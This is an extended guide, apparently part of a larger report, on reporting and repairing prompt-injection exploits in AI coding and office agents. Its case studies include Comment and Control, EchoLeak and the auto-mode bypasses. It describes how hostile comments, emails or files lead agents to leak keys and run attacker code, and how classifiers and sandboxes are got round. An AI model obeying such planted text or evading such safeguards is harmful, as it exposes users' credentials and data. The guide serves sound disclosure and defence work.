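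| Harness | The action breaks a rule that the harness should enforce, such as a required permission prompt | A change to the code | A bug |
| Configuration | The effect disappears when the researcher restores the defaults or removes unneeded access | Narrower access or safer defaults | The user's choice, unless the risky setting is the default |

Vendors most readily recognize a bug when it is in the harness, because the researcher can point to a rule that the product broke. For example, Ayush Paul found a leak in Claude's chat that broke such a rule. As Willison explains, the harness let Claude open only addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, to stop a hostile page from making it send data to an address the attacker chose. The rule made an exception for links on pages Claude had already opened, and Paul used it. Retraining might have made the model less likely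 to be fooled by his web page, but removing the exception closed the route even if the model was fooled. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself.

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code is harder to categorize because the model never obeyed hostile instructions. It unpacked an archive from the attacker's website, then ran a program that loaded the attacker's code from the unpacked files. The classifier in auto mode allowed this, and in a few runs it then blocked Claude's attempt to shut down the malicious program. Reporting this simply as prompt injection would invite the reply that no injection took place. It would be better to report that the harness let untrusted files run with the user's access, since Anthropic can change that.

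Configuration faults cause the most disputes. If a user turned off every permission prompt and gave the agent passwords it did not need, the vendor can fairly point to those choices, but the vendor is responsible if the product shipped that way. The researcher should therefore test with the default settings first and list every change from them. An exploit that works only after three changes may still deserve a report, but the vendor will probably stop trusting a researcher who leaves them out.

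### Measuring how often it works

Suppose a coding assistant leaks the dummy secret in three runs out of five. The researcher could report a success rate of 60 per cent, but five runs say little about the true rate. A confidence interval shows how little. For a rate measured over a small number of runs, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which *The Framing Gap* also uses because it behaves well near 0 and 100 per cent:

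(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For three successes in five runs, the first part of the numerator is 0.6 + 0.384 = 0.984, the part after the ± is 0.576, and the denominator is 1.768. The interval runs from 0.408 ÷ 1.768 to 1.560 ÷ 1.768, or about 23 to 88 per cent. If a researcher calculated many intervals this way, about 95 in 100 would contain the true rate.

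| Successes | Runs | Measured rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 12 | 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 | 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

OpenAI's announcement of its 50 per cent rule does not specify a number of runs. Three successes in five runs and 12 in 20 both meet the requirement as measured, but in either case the true success rate could be below half. At a measured rate of 60 per cent, a researcher needs about 100 runs before the lower end of the confidence interval reaches 50 per cent. An exploit that works nearly every time needs far fewer.

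If none of n runs succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, a limit known as the rule of three. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the true rate. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is large. After twenty failures in twenty runs, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 15 per cent. For the email challenge, the limit is 3/6,000, or 0.05 per cent.

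This figure is too optimistic because the rule holds only if every run is independent and has the same chance of success. The 6,000 emails came from about 2,000 people, many of whom sent variations on one idea, and the assistant reading them remembered earlier attacks. Counting people rather than emails raises the limit to 0.15 per cent, which still applies only to attackers like those who took part.

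Repeated runs of one scenario have the same problem. Twenty runs with a single hostile comment, each in a fresh session, give a fair estimate of how often that comment works on that task, but they are not twenty separate tests of the product, because they share the wording, the files and the user's request. The wording alone can decide the result. In *The Framing Gap*, the success rate of one attack mechanism ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the phrasing.

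Statisticians correct for this by replacing the number of runs, n, with an effective number, n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ten scenarios, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs count as about 18 independent ones. If all runs of the same scenario ended the same way, the 100 runs would count as only ten. The same caution applies to the auto-mode evaluation, because its 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios.

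Success rates can vary widely between scenarios. CAISI repeated attacks with five malicious goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had had a 57 per cent chance on each try, nearly all would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so some evidently kept failing while others worked almost every time. Because the average hides this variation, CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately, especially as some do much more damage than others.

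Results can also differ from one day to the next. *The Framing Gap* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o twice with an identical set-up and counted leaks in 51 of 160 runs (32 per cent) the first time and 64 of 160 (40 per cent) the second. Chance alone could explain the difference, but a hosted model may also change between sessions, so the researcher should record the date and time of every run.

Before starting, the researcher should decide what counts as a success and how many runs to make, and afterwards report every run. Someone who tries thirty wordings and reports the best one's success rate from those same runs will overstate it, because its result was probably partly luck. Measuring that wording again in new runs removes most of the error.

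### What the report should contain

CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* advises researchers to give enough detail for the vendor to understand the flaw and fix it. For an agent, a good report covers these points, here filled in for the hypothetical coding assistant:

- **Product and version.** The version of the harness, the name of the model, and the dates of the runs.
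- **Settings.** The permission mode, the tools connected, whether a sandbox was on, and every change from the defaults.
- **Attacker's access.** The attacker can post a comment in a repository that the user will open, and needs no account on the user's machine.
- **User actions.** The user asks for a code review and approves nothing further.
- **Effect.** The contents of a private file reach a server that the attacker controls.
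- **Rate.** 12 of 20 runs in fresh sessions, with an interval of 39 to 78 per cent, and no leaks in 20 runs without the hostile comment.
- **Suggested remedy.** The harness should ask the user before it sends data to a new address.

The researcher sends the proof of concept with the report, through the vendor's private channel. CERT/CC also recommends explaining how the researcher found the flaw, including any tools used, and mentioning any date by which they plan to publish or present it. A suggested fix helps most when it does not depend on the model behaving better, because the vendor has probably already heard that its model should ignore hostile text.

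*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. It shares most of its basic fields with an ordinary security report, which names the product, describes the flaw, shows how an attacker could exploit it and explains the impact. The form also asks how common the behaviour is, whom it affects, and which policy or reasonable expectation it violates. For flaws that show up only over many trials, it asks for a statistical argument and the material needed to repeat the trials.

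An ordinary report can leave these out because a single demonstration usually proves that a software bug exists, and a breach of a security boundary is plainly a violation. Neither is reliably true for agents. The question about expectations is especially useful because the researcher has to name the promise that the product broke before the vendor can reply that there was none. But the form also covers harms such as biased answers, so parts of it add little to a report about leaked files. If a vendor has its own form, it is simplest to use that and add the rate and the broken expectation.

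### When several vendors share the flaw

The same hostile text may work against agents from several companies. CERT/CC distinguishes vertical supply chains, in which one vendor writes the fix and others pass it on, from horizontal ones, in which each vendor has to change its own product. A flaw in a shared tool for connecting agents to email would be vertical. An injection that works on five companies' agents is mostly horizontal, since each company has its own harness, though some may rent the same model.

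Sometimes there is no obvious vendor. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives the example of a weakness in every image or text classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard method. Whoever described the method cannot repair the products that use it, and outsiders often cannot tell which products those are.

For a horizontal flaw, the researcher should test each product separately and send each vendor its own results, because an exploit's success rate on one product is a poor guide to its rate on another. The researcher should send the reports at about the same time, propose the same publication date in each, and mention that other vendors are involved. Otherwise the first company to announce a fix may reveal the flaw to attackers before the other companies have fixed it. The publication date should usually be earlier than it would be for a single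 vendor. CERT/CC advises shorter embargoes (periods in which everyone keeps the flaw private) as more parties join, because the chance of a leak grows quickly.

Reporting an exploit to the affected companies can work well. Researchers found a way to recover the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reported it to all three. Willison relays their account that every company acknowledged the report and that the attack then stopped working.

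CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* suggests bringing in a third party when there are too many vendors to handle alone, when the researcher is new to disclosure or short of time, or when researcher and vendor disagree. It lists disputes over whether anyone can reproduce the behaviour and whether it matters for security, which are the two most likely to arise over an agent. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says a coordinator can also pass on a report from a researcher who wishes to stay anonymous. Researchers can ask CERT/CC for help through its online reporting form. FIRST, an association of security response teams, has guidelines for flaws that affect many companies at once, which Security Magazine describes in *FIRST updates coordination principles for multi-party vulnerability coordination and disclosure*.

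A coordinator cannot make vendors answer. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two ways to get chatbots from several companies to break their safety rules. CERT/CC notified five vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. Of the seven, only DeepSeek supplied a statement for the record, calling the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. According to the notice, vendors had altered their services to block the jailbreaks, so some vendors acted without commenting publicly.

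These were jailbreaks rather than attacks on agents, and CERT/CC rated them low-severity. An exploit that steals files might get more replies. Coordinators also have limited staff and choose which cases to take, so a researcher who asks for help should agree with them at the start on who will contact each vendor and who will follow up.

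## How vendors repair and announce a reported exploit

A vendor that accepts a report has to reproduce the exploit, rate its severity, choose a repair and test it. The vendor may then pay the researcher, and it decides what to tell users. The researcher can follow much of this in private correspondence with the vendor. Users see only the announcement, and vendors don't announce every repair.

### One attack on three vendors

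On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he called Comment and Control. It worked against agents that run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs on events in a code repository, such as a stranger proposing a change (a pull request) or reporting a problem (an issue). According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attack affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for flaws; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which does routine coding tasks; and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan found the Anthropic flaw first, then tested the other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

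The attacker only had to write a title, an issue or a comment in the target repository. The project's owners had given each job access keys so that the agent could work. The hostile text got the agent to collect those keys and post them on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically. Copilot started only when a developer assigned it the issue, but the attacker could hide the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display. By default, GitHub withholds keys from jobs triggered by pull requests from an outsider's copy of the project, but some owners override this.

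According to The Next Web, Anthropic received the report in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, which let their holder act on a repository, and confirmed that it could. In November it raised its severity rating for the attack from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. Google accepted the report it received and paid $1,337.

GitHub at first closed the report, telling Guan that it already knew of the issue and could not reproduce it. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account of what followed. He replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to keep these keys away from the commands the agent runs. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, though it still called the flaw an architectural limitation it had already identified. The evidence probably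 helped because it showed a protection failing, which is harder to dismiss than an agent following an outsider's instructions.

### How vendors rate severity

Vendors commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The person scoring a flaw answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the product and what damage follows, and a formula turns the answers into a number. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose damage stays within the security boundary of the attacked product, the formula is:

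Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A measure the loss of confidentiality (the attacker can read data), integrity (the attacker can alter it) and availability (the attacker can stop the product working). Each is 0.56 for a high loss and 0 for none. The other factors cover the route of attack (AV), its complexity (AC), the privileges the attacker needs (PR) and whether a user has to act (UI). They are larger when the attack is easier.

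The score depends heavily on the answers. For one leak in Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316, the security company Intruder lists a score of 9.1, while the draft score in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) is 5.3. Changing one answer at a time accounts for the whole gap:

| Assumptions about the attack | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can read and alter data, and the attack is simple and needs no user action | 5.18 | 3.89 | 9.1 |
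| The same, but the attacker can only read data | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| The same, and a user has to do something | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| The same, and success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | 3.60 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

The official description mentions only data leaking out, so the assumption behind the 9.1 score, that the attacker can also alter data, is hard to justify. Dropping that assumption lowers the score more than either of the other changes. The official record gives a score of 6.0 under version 4.0, which uses a different scoring method.

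CVSS does not measure how often an attack works. A scorer can rate an unreliable attack as more complex, but version 3.1 has only two complexity levels, so a prompt injection that succeeds half the time may get the same score as one that succeeds once in twenty attempts.

The payments for Comment and Control did not follow severity. Anthropic rated its flaw critical and paid the least. GitHub, which first said its flaw did not present a significant security risk, paid five times as much. Anthropic's rules allow $100 for a documentation change, but it also changed the product. Severity scores don't reliably predict bounties because they describe the damage an attacker could do, while bounties reflect what the vendor has chosen to pay for.

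### Choosing where to repair

Some vendors reply that the reported behaviour is intended. A vendor that decides to act can change the model, the harness or the product's settings, and each change protects users from different things.

| Repair | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Lowers the success rate of the reported attack, and often of similar ones | Some attempts still succeed, and a later model may lose the improvement |
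| Adding warnings to the model's standing instructions | Lowers the success rate quickly, without retraining | The model may ignore the warnings, and its tools stay the same |
| Adding or improving a classifier | Blocks text or actions that resemble known attacks | Attacks that look ordinary |
| Adding a rule to the harness | Blocks a given action every time, whatever the model requests | Other routes to the same effect |
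| Changing a default setting | Protects users who have not chosen their own settings | Users who restore the old setting |
| Removing a capability | Stops every attack that needs it | Attacks through the remaining tools, and users lose a function |

Google responded to Comment and Control by adding warnings to the standing instructions of its Gemini agent. Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent still had the same tools, so an attacker who got past the warnings could do as much damage as before. The warnings may well have made the attack less reliable, but that is hard to judge without success rates from before and after the change.

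Anthropic added a harness rule that blocked the command Guan had used to find the keys. Such a blocklist forbids particular commands and permits the rest, and Guan pointed out that another common command gives the same result. He recommended an allowlist, which permits only the commands an agent needs. A security reviewer that only reads code may need very few. Guan had not attempted a full bypass after the change, so his claim that the attack still worked in principle is an inference, though the alternative command makes it plausible.

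Anthropic already uses the stricter approach elsewhere. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode requires the user's approval for commands that match no rule and for any command the harness cannot fully analyse. This works when a developer is there to answer, but a GitHub job may run with nobody watching, so its harness has to either refuse the command or let it through.

In March 2026, GitHub published a roadmap for Actions that included keys with a narrower reach and a firewall for outgoing traffic, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. An agent that obeys hostile text would then have less to steal and fewer places to send it. The firewall would not help much against this attack if it still let the agent post to GitHub, because the attack sent the keys out through GitHub. Guan got keys out of the Copilot agent this way even though it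 already had a firewall.

Removing a capability is the surest repair, but it makes the product less useful. Since Anthropic closed the leak that Ayush Paul reported, Claude's chat can no longer open a page that it could find only through a link on another page, which limits its use for research. Anthropic refused Paul a bounty, saying it already knew of the problem, but outsiders can't check that unless Anthropic shows a dated record. If a vendor did know of a leak before the report, it also has to explain why the leak was still open.

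After any repair, the vendor should run the original exploit again. A retrained model needs many runs with varied wording, while one run is usually enough to confirm that a harness rule blocks the reported command. Finding other ways to achieve the same effect takes longer, and vendors often learn of them from later reports.

### When the weakness moves

Elad Meged of Novee Security sent Anthropic a series of such reports. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), he first disclosed his findings in late July 2026 and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. He had tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own GitHub repositories, with the vendors' default settings.

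His first target was Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in GitHub jobs. Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported, and each fix helped him find the next. "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved," he said in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. By the last round he could recover secrets without connecting to a server of his own, changing any files or leaving a log.

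The final flaw is the one with the disputed CVSS score. Novee reported it through HackerOne, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*. According to the official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code could open any page on one pre-approved website without a permission prompt, even where the owner had restricted its tools. An attacker who got text in front of the agent could use requests to their own files on that site to covertly send out stolen data. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until version 2.1.163 repaired it.

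Anthropic's repairs reduced the danger. SC Media describes an earlier flaw that let hidden instructions in an issue run code on the machine handling the job, which could also have let an attacker change the repository. The final flaw only leaked data. Meged said that the fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy and that Anthropic had treated him well. But he criticized paying a bounty for each bypass, because it encourages a vendor to treat every report as a separate bug when several may share one cause.

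Meged thinks the cause was that the harness judged an action once and relied on that judgement in later steps. A command that only reads a file may be safe when the output stays on the developer's own screen, but it leaks the file if the next step publishes the output in a public comment. He recommends checking again when each result is used. This would cover more than a ban on one command, but would be harder to build because the harness would have to track where every piece of data came from and where it might go.

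Google made a wider change to Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. Google's advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* (2026), scored the flaws at 10.0, the maximum. In automated jobs, the agent had trusted the settings files in any project it opened, so a hostile project could run code. A second flaw affected a mode that skips permission prompts. Owners could list the commands they allowed, but the harness ignored the list's details, so allowing one harmless command could allow every command.

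SecurityWeek reported that the attack on Gemini CLI involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model. That description fits the settings-file flaw, an ordinary software bug, but the advisory lists prompt injection as a way to exploit the second flaw.

Google's repair required owners to state explicitly that they trusted a folder before the agent would load the folder's settings, and it made the harness enforce the list of commands. Google warned that some automated jobs would stop working or fail silently until their owners changed them. This disruption may explain why vendors often prefer narrower repairs. Jobs that always fetch the latest version received the new rules automatically, but owners who had set their jobs to use an older version had to upgrade. Google also told owners to review their jobs' settings, and those whose jobs handled strangers' text had to follow its guidance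 on making them safer.

OpenAI's case concerned Codex, its coding agent. A job may run Codex in several stages that share one set of files, including a file of standing instructions for the agent. Hostile text that reached this file in one stage could steer the agent in the next. According to *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. In effect, it treated the problem as one of how owners set up their jobs. The researchers warned that other organisations with similar jobs might still be vulnerable. Those organisations have to find the documentation and act on it.

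Vendors can often repair their own repositories much faster than their customers can repair theirs. Aikido Security had earlier found a similar weakness in several companies' GitHub jobs, including Google's. Daelman wrote in *PromptPwnd* that Google patched its own Gemini CLI repository within four days and that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. A vendor's patch to its own repository does not change jobs other companies have already set up.

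### Repairs on the vendor's servers

Hosted products avoid part of this problem. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and send information from the documents to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

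Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers and told customers they did not need to do anything. It assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical, at 9.3. Microsoft also repaired SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, on its servers. Server-side repairs keep customers from remaining on an old version by mistake.

An announcement is still useful after the repair. A company whose staff used Copilot before then may want to search its records for signs of a leak, and to do that it needs to know what to look for and roughly when the flaw was open.

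### Who misses a silent fix

None of the three vendors had published an advisory or a CVE for Comment and Control when Guan described it. According to The Next Web, he was concerned that users of older versions might never learn they were exposed, because vulnerability scanners look for CVEs and security teams had no advisory to track.

The setup example in Anthropic's documentation fetches the current version of Claude Code Security Review each time a job runs, so owners who copied it received the repair without knowing it existed. Owners who had pinned the job to one version still had the flaw. Many careful owners pin versions because an attacker who takes over a tool's repository could otherwise slip new code into their jobs.

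Updating is not enough for anyone whose keys an attacker has already copied, because the keys keep working until the owner replaces them. An owner who has never heard of the flaw has little reason to do so. Guan also found that the keys could appear in GitHub job logs, which few people read, so a theft can happen without leaving a visible comment.

Anthropic did add a warning to its documentation that the reviewer is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks". The warning helps people who are deciding whether to install the reviewer, but it is much less likely to reach those who had already installed it, since few people reread the installation notes of a tool that seems to work.

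Keeping quiet about a flaw protects users very little when the repair is public. Anthropic had published the code of its security reviewer, so attackers who watch for changes could read the repair and learn about the flaw, while most owners would not. Silence may still make sense for a hosted product whose code outsiders can't see, because attackers can learn from an advisory where to look, and Meged's experience suggests that a partial repair can point them to the next weakness.

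Besides Comment and Control, Anthropic quietly repaired another flaw that Guan found. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* reports that the flaw let an attacker bypass the limits on which network addresses Claude Code's sandbox could reach. Combined with prompt injection, it could expose a developer's credentials. It was present from October 2025 until Anthropic patched it in March 2026.

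### When a CVE fits an agent flaw

A CVE entry fits a flaw most easily when the vendor can name the affected versions and the version that fixes it. Harness flaws usually meet both conditions, even if an attacker needs prompt injection to reach them. For example, the entry for CVE-2026-54316 classifies the fault as an overly permissive list of allowed inputs and treats the attacker's ability to get text into Claude's context as a condition of the attack.

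CVEs are poorly suited to a model's general tendency to follow hostile text. Every version has this tendency to some degree, no release removes it, and different wordings of one attack could produce hundreds of entries that nobody could act on. A CVE is useful when an injection exposes a specific failure, such as a filter that does not work or a tool the agent should not have had.

By that test, at least the Anthropic part of Comment and Control could have received a CVE, because Anthropic had confirmed the flaw, rated it critical and changed the code. The Next Web notes that another Anthropic tool, which connects agents to Git, had already received three CVEs. The case for a CVE is less clear for Google's repair, which only changed the model's instructions, but Google could still have notified owners that their keys had been at risk.

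Vendors have considerable control over which flaws receive CVE numbers, because many are CVE Numbering Authorities, the organisations that assign the numbers, for their own products. The CVE Program's rules that took effect in August 2024 forbid an authority to decide on the basis of technology alone, for example by refusing a number simply because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. They also encourage authorities to assign a number when a flaw could cause significant harm or when others need to act or assess their risk. A researcher can appeal against a refusal within the programme.

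A CVE number can also arrive late. Google published its advisory on Gemini CLI on 24 April, and three days later Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2026) listed no CVE for the flaw. The official record of CVE-2026-12537, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), dates from 24 June. Snyk's customers already had a warning, but a security team that relied on CVEs alone would have waited two months. The description in the official record covers only the flaw in loading settings files, not the ignored list of commands.

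Google's advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, while the CVE record credits Meged and Devansh Batham. If several people found the flaws within a short time, attackers could probably have found them too. The US cyber security agency CISA noted no evidence of exploitation when the records for this flaw and for CVE-2026-54316 appeared, but an attack through a GitHub job may leave few traces.

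### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of these announcements compulsory. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network ("products with digital elements") when companies supply them commercially in the EU. A coding assistant or browser that a user installs would normally qualify. The Act also covers processing on remote servers if one of the product's functions depends on it and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it.

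The Act generally does not cover services that people use entirely through a website, though other EU rules cover many of them. It is more likely to cover an agent inside an installed office program than the same agent on a web page, although a user might notice no difference. If the maker of a coding assistant rents its model from another company, the maker is responsible for the assistant, but it is less clear how far the Act applies to the rented model. The main duties also do not apply to free software that nobody supplies commercially, so a free GitHub tool that needs a paid AI service may be a borderline case.

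The Act's first reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must:

- send an early warning within 24 hours to the responsible national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours
- send a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available.

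The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk. These duties cover products already on the market, but apply only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A researcher's proof of concept on a test account does not trigger them, and on the published evidence, Guan's report to Anthropic would not have either.

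The duties that matter more for such reports apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. They must repair vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates free of charge, with some exceptions for custom-made products. Once an update is available, they must publish a description of the flaw, the products it affects, its severity and what users should do. They may postpone publication in justified cases to give users time to install the update.

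This would make it much harder for a vendor to repair a covered product silently. But products that reached the market before that date are covered only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. The publication duty also applies only when an update exists. If a vendor decides that an agent's response to hostile text is intended behaviour and changes nothing, it has no repaired flaw to announce.

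## Judging a vendor's reply that the behaviour is intended

A vendor that calls a reported exploit intended behaviour will usually close the report, and users then get no fix, advisory or CVE. The researcher has to decide whether to accept the answer, appeal it or publish, which depends largely on whether the vendor is right. Vendors word this reply in several ways that sound alike but mean different things.

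### Five replies and how to test them

| Reply | What the vendor claims | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not a security boundary" | It never undertook to keep this protection intact | Current and older documentation, and whether the vendor has repaired other ways through the same protection |
| "Expected behaviour" | The product did what its designers meant it to do | The vendor's account of what the product blocks, compared with the effect on the user |
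| "The user approved it" | A person agreed to this action | What the permission prompt displayed, and whether it revealed the effect |
| "Known issue" | The vendor found the flaw first | A dated record, a public notice or a planned repair |
| "Cannot be fixed in the model" | No training would reliably stop the behaviour | Repeating the exploit with a stricter setting or a sandbox |

Older documentation matters because vendors rewrite it. Anthropic once described the limits on where Claude Code could write files as "a clear security boundary". It now says that the limit in manual mode is a permission prompt, and that a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. The new wording is more accurate, but a researcher who bypassed the limit under the old wording would have had a good answer to the vendor's reply that it was "not a security boundary", provided they had kept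 a dated copy of the page.

"Expected behaviour" can refer to what the agent did or to the result. The designers of a coding assistant expect it to open web pages and run programs, but presumably not to give a stranger control of the user's machine, even if they allowed every step that led there. A researcher who gets this reply should ask which the vendor means. If the vendor means only the steps, it hasn't yet answered the report.

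The claim that the user approved an action has some basis in older documentation, where Anthropic told users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." In auto mode, though, Anthropic applies a demanding standard of consent. If the classifier has blocked an action, a message from the user clears the block only if it names both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. By that standard, a user who clicks "yes" to a harmless-looking command does not approve an effect that the prompt never showed. In auto mode the user often clicks nothing, so the vendor can only argue that the user accepted the mode.

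A vendor that replies "known issue" concedes that the flaw exists. The reply may justify refusing a bounty, but it doesn't justify leaving users uninformed.

A vendor is usually right that the problem cannot be fixed in the model, for the reasons the NCSC's David C gave, but the vendor also controls the harness and the default settings. The researcher can repeat the exploit with the vendor's sandbox turned on. If the exploit then fails, a remedy exists, and the disagreement is about why the sandbox is off by default.

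### Rehberger's report on auto mode

On 26 August 2026 Johann Rehberger published a report showing that hostile web content could make Claude Code run an attacker's code on the user's machine when the user had asked it only to summarise a page. He tested three variants of the attack against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, five times each. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that they succeeded three, three and four times, or 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Pooling the variants gives ten successes in 15 runs, with a Wilson interval of about 42 to 85 per cent if all three were equally effective. Even a rate at the low end of that interval would make the attack serious.

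Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He paraphrased the rest of the reply as saying that auto mode exists for convenience and that its classifier does what it can without guaranteeing security. Crosley, who writes a guide to Claude Code, says Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and thought nobody should expect a classifier to catch a determined attack assembled from individually harmless steps. Anthropic did not answer The Register's request for comment, and The Next Web found no public comment afterwards, so the wording of the reply rests on Rehberger's account.

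Anthropic's published statements support much of it. The company warns in its current documentation that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety". In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), it wrote that the mode relies on classifiers and so "does not eliminate risk". It had reported in an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic evidently did not invent this limit to dismiss Rehberger.

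Other parts of the documentation are harder to reconcile with the reply. Anthropic lists "downloading and executing code" among the actions the classifier blocks by default, and says it also blocks actions that appear to be driven by hostile content. A user could reasonably take this to cover a web page that causes an attacker's code to run. The documentation also advises against relying on auto mode for sensitive operations, but few people would think of summarising a web page as one. So the reply is fair about the classifier, which nobody promised would be perfect, but much less convincing if it implies that users had been told which everyday tasks carried the risk.

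Crosley notes that Anthropic changed auto mode six days after the report. A new version of Claude Code stopped automatically approving certain kinds of access, including some attempts to get around network limits, and began to ask once before the agent first read a file outside the project. Anthropic did not claim that these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack, and Crosley does not assume that they would.

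### What the Trajectory Labs evaluation measured

None of the 720 attempts in Trajectory Labs' evaluation succeeded, which seems to contradict Rehberger's results. Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode. It counted an attempt as a success if, outside the test, it would have led to irreversible harm such as stolen data or financial fraud.

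The safer count here is the 72 scenarios rather than the 720 attempts. Suppose that an attack works reliably in a share q of all similar scenarios. The chance that 72 scenarios chosen at random include none of these is (1 − q)⁷². Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 0.04

Given this result, reliable attacks could still exist in about 4 per cent of similar scenarios. An attack that works only occasionally can also go undetected in ten runs.

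The 4 per cent bound applies only to scenarios like those in the test, which were prompt injections. In Rehberger's attack, the attacker's files instead made an ordinary step harmful. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, settled on the name "confused environment attack" for this. A model could resist every hostile instruction and still fall for such an attack, so an evaluation with no successful attacks and a report of an attack that works most of the time can both be accurate.

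The evaluation also shows less about auto mode than the headline figure suggests. With all permission checks bypassed, 0.09 per cent of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, or two of 2,160 attempts if the figure covers the same three models. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, which left auto mode almost nothing to block. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 per cent of attacks succeeded with full access and about 6 per cent when Codex used a comparable automatic reviewer, so a reviewer can help a good deal when the model is more vulnerable.

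Anthropic disclosed two other limits. The evaluation used generic browser tools without either vendor's own browser protections, which may have made the products look weaker than they are. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which probably made the products look stronger than they are, since CAISI succeeded much more often with attacks it had developed for the model under test.

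The same announcement includes a more direct test of the classifier, in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic points out that these attacks were designed to find failures, so the classifier should miss less in ordinary use. But Rehberger's attack was also designed to find failures, so the 7 per cent is a better guide than the zero to what a determined attacker might achieve. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that prompt injections hidden in a software library led Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code, including with Sonnet 5, one of the three models in the Trajectory Labs test.

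### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

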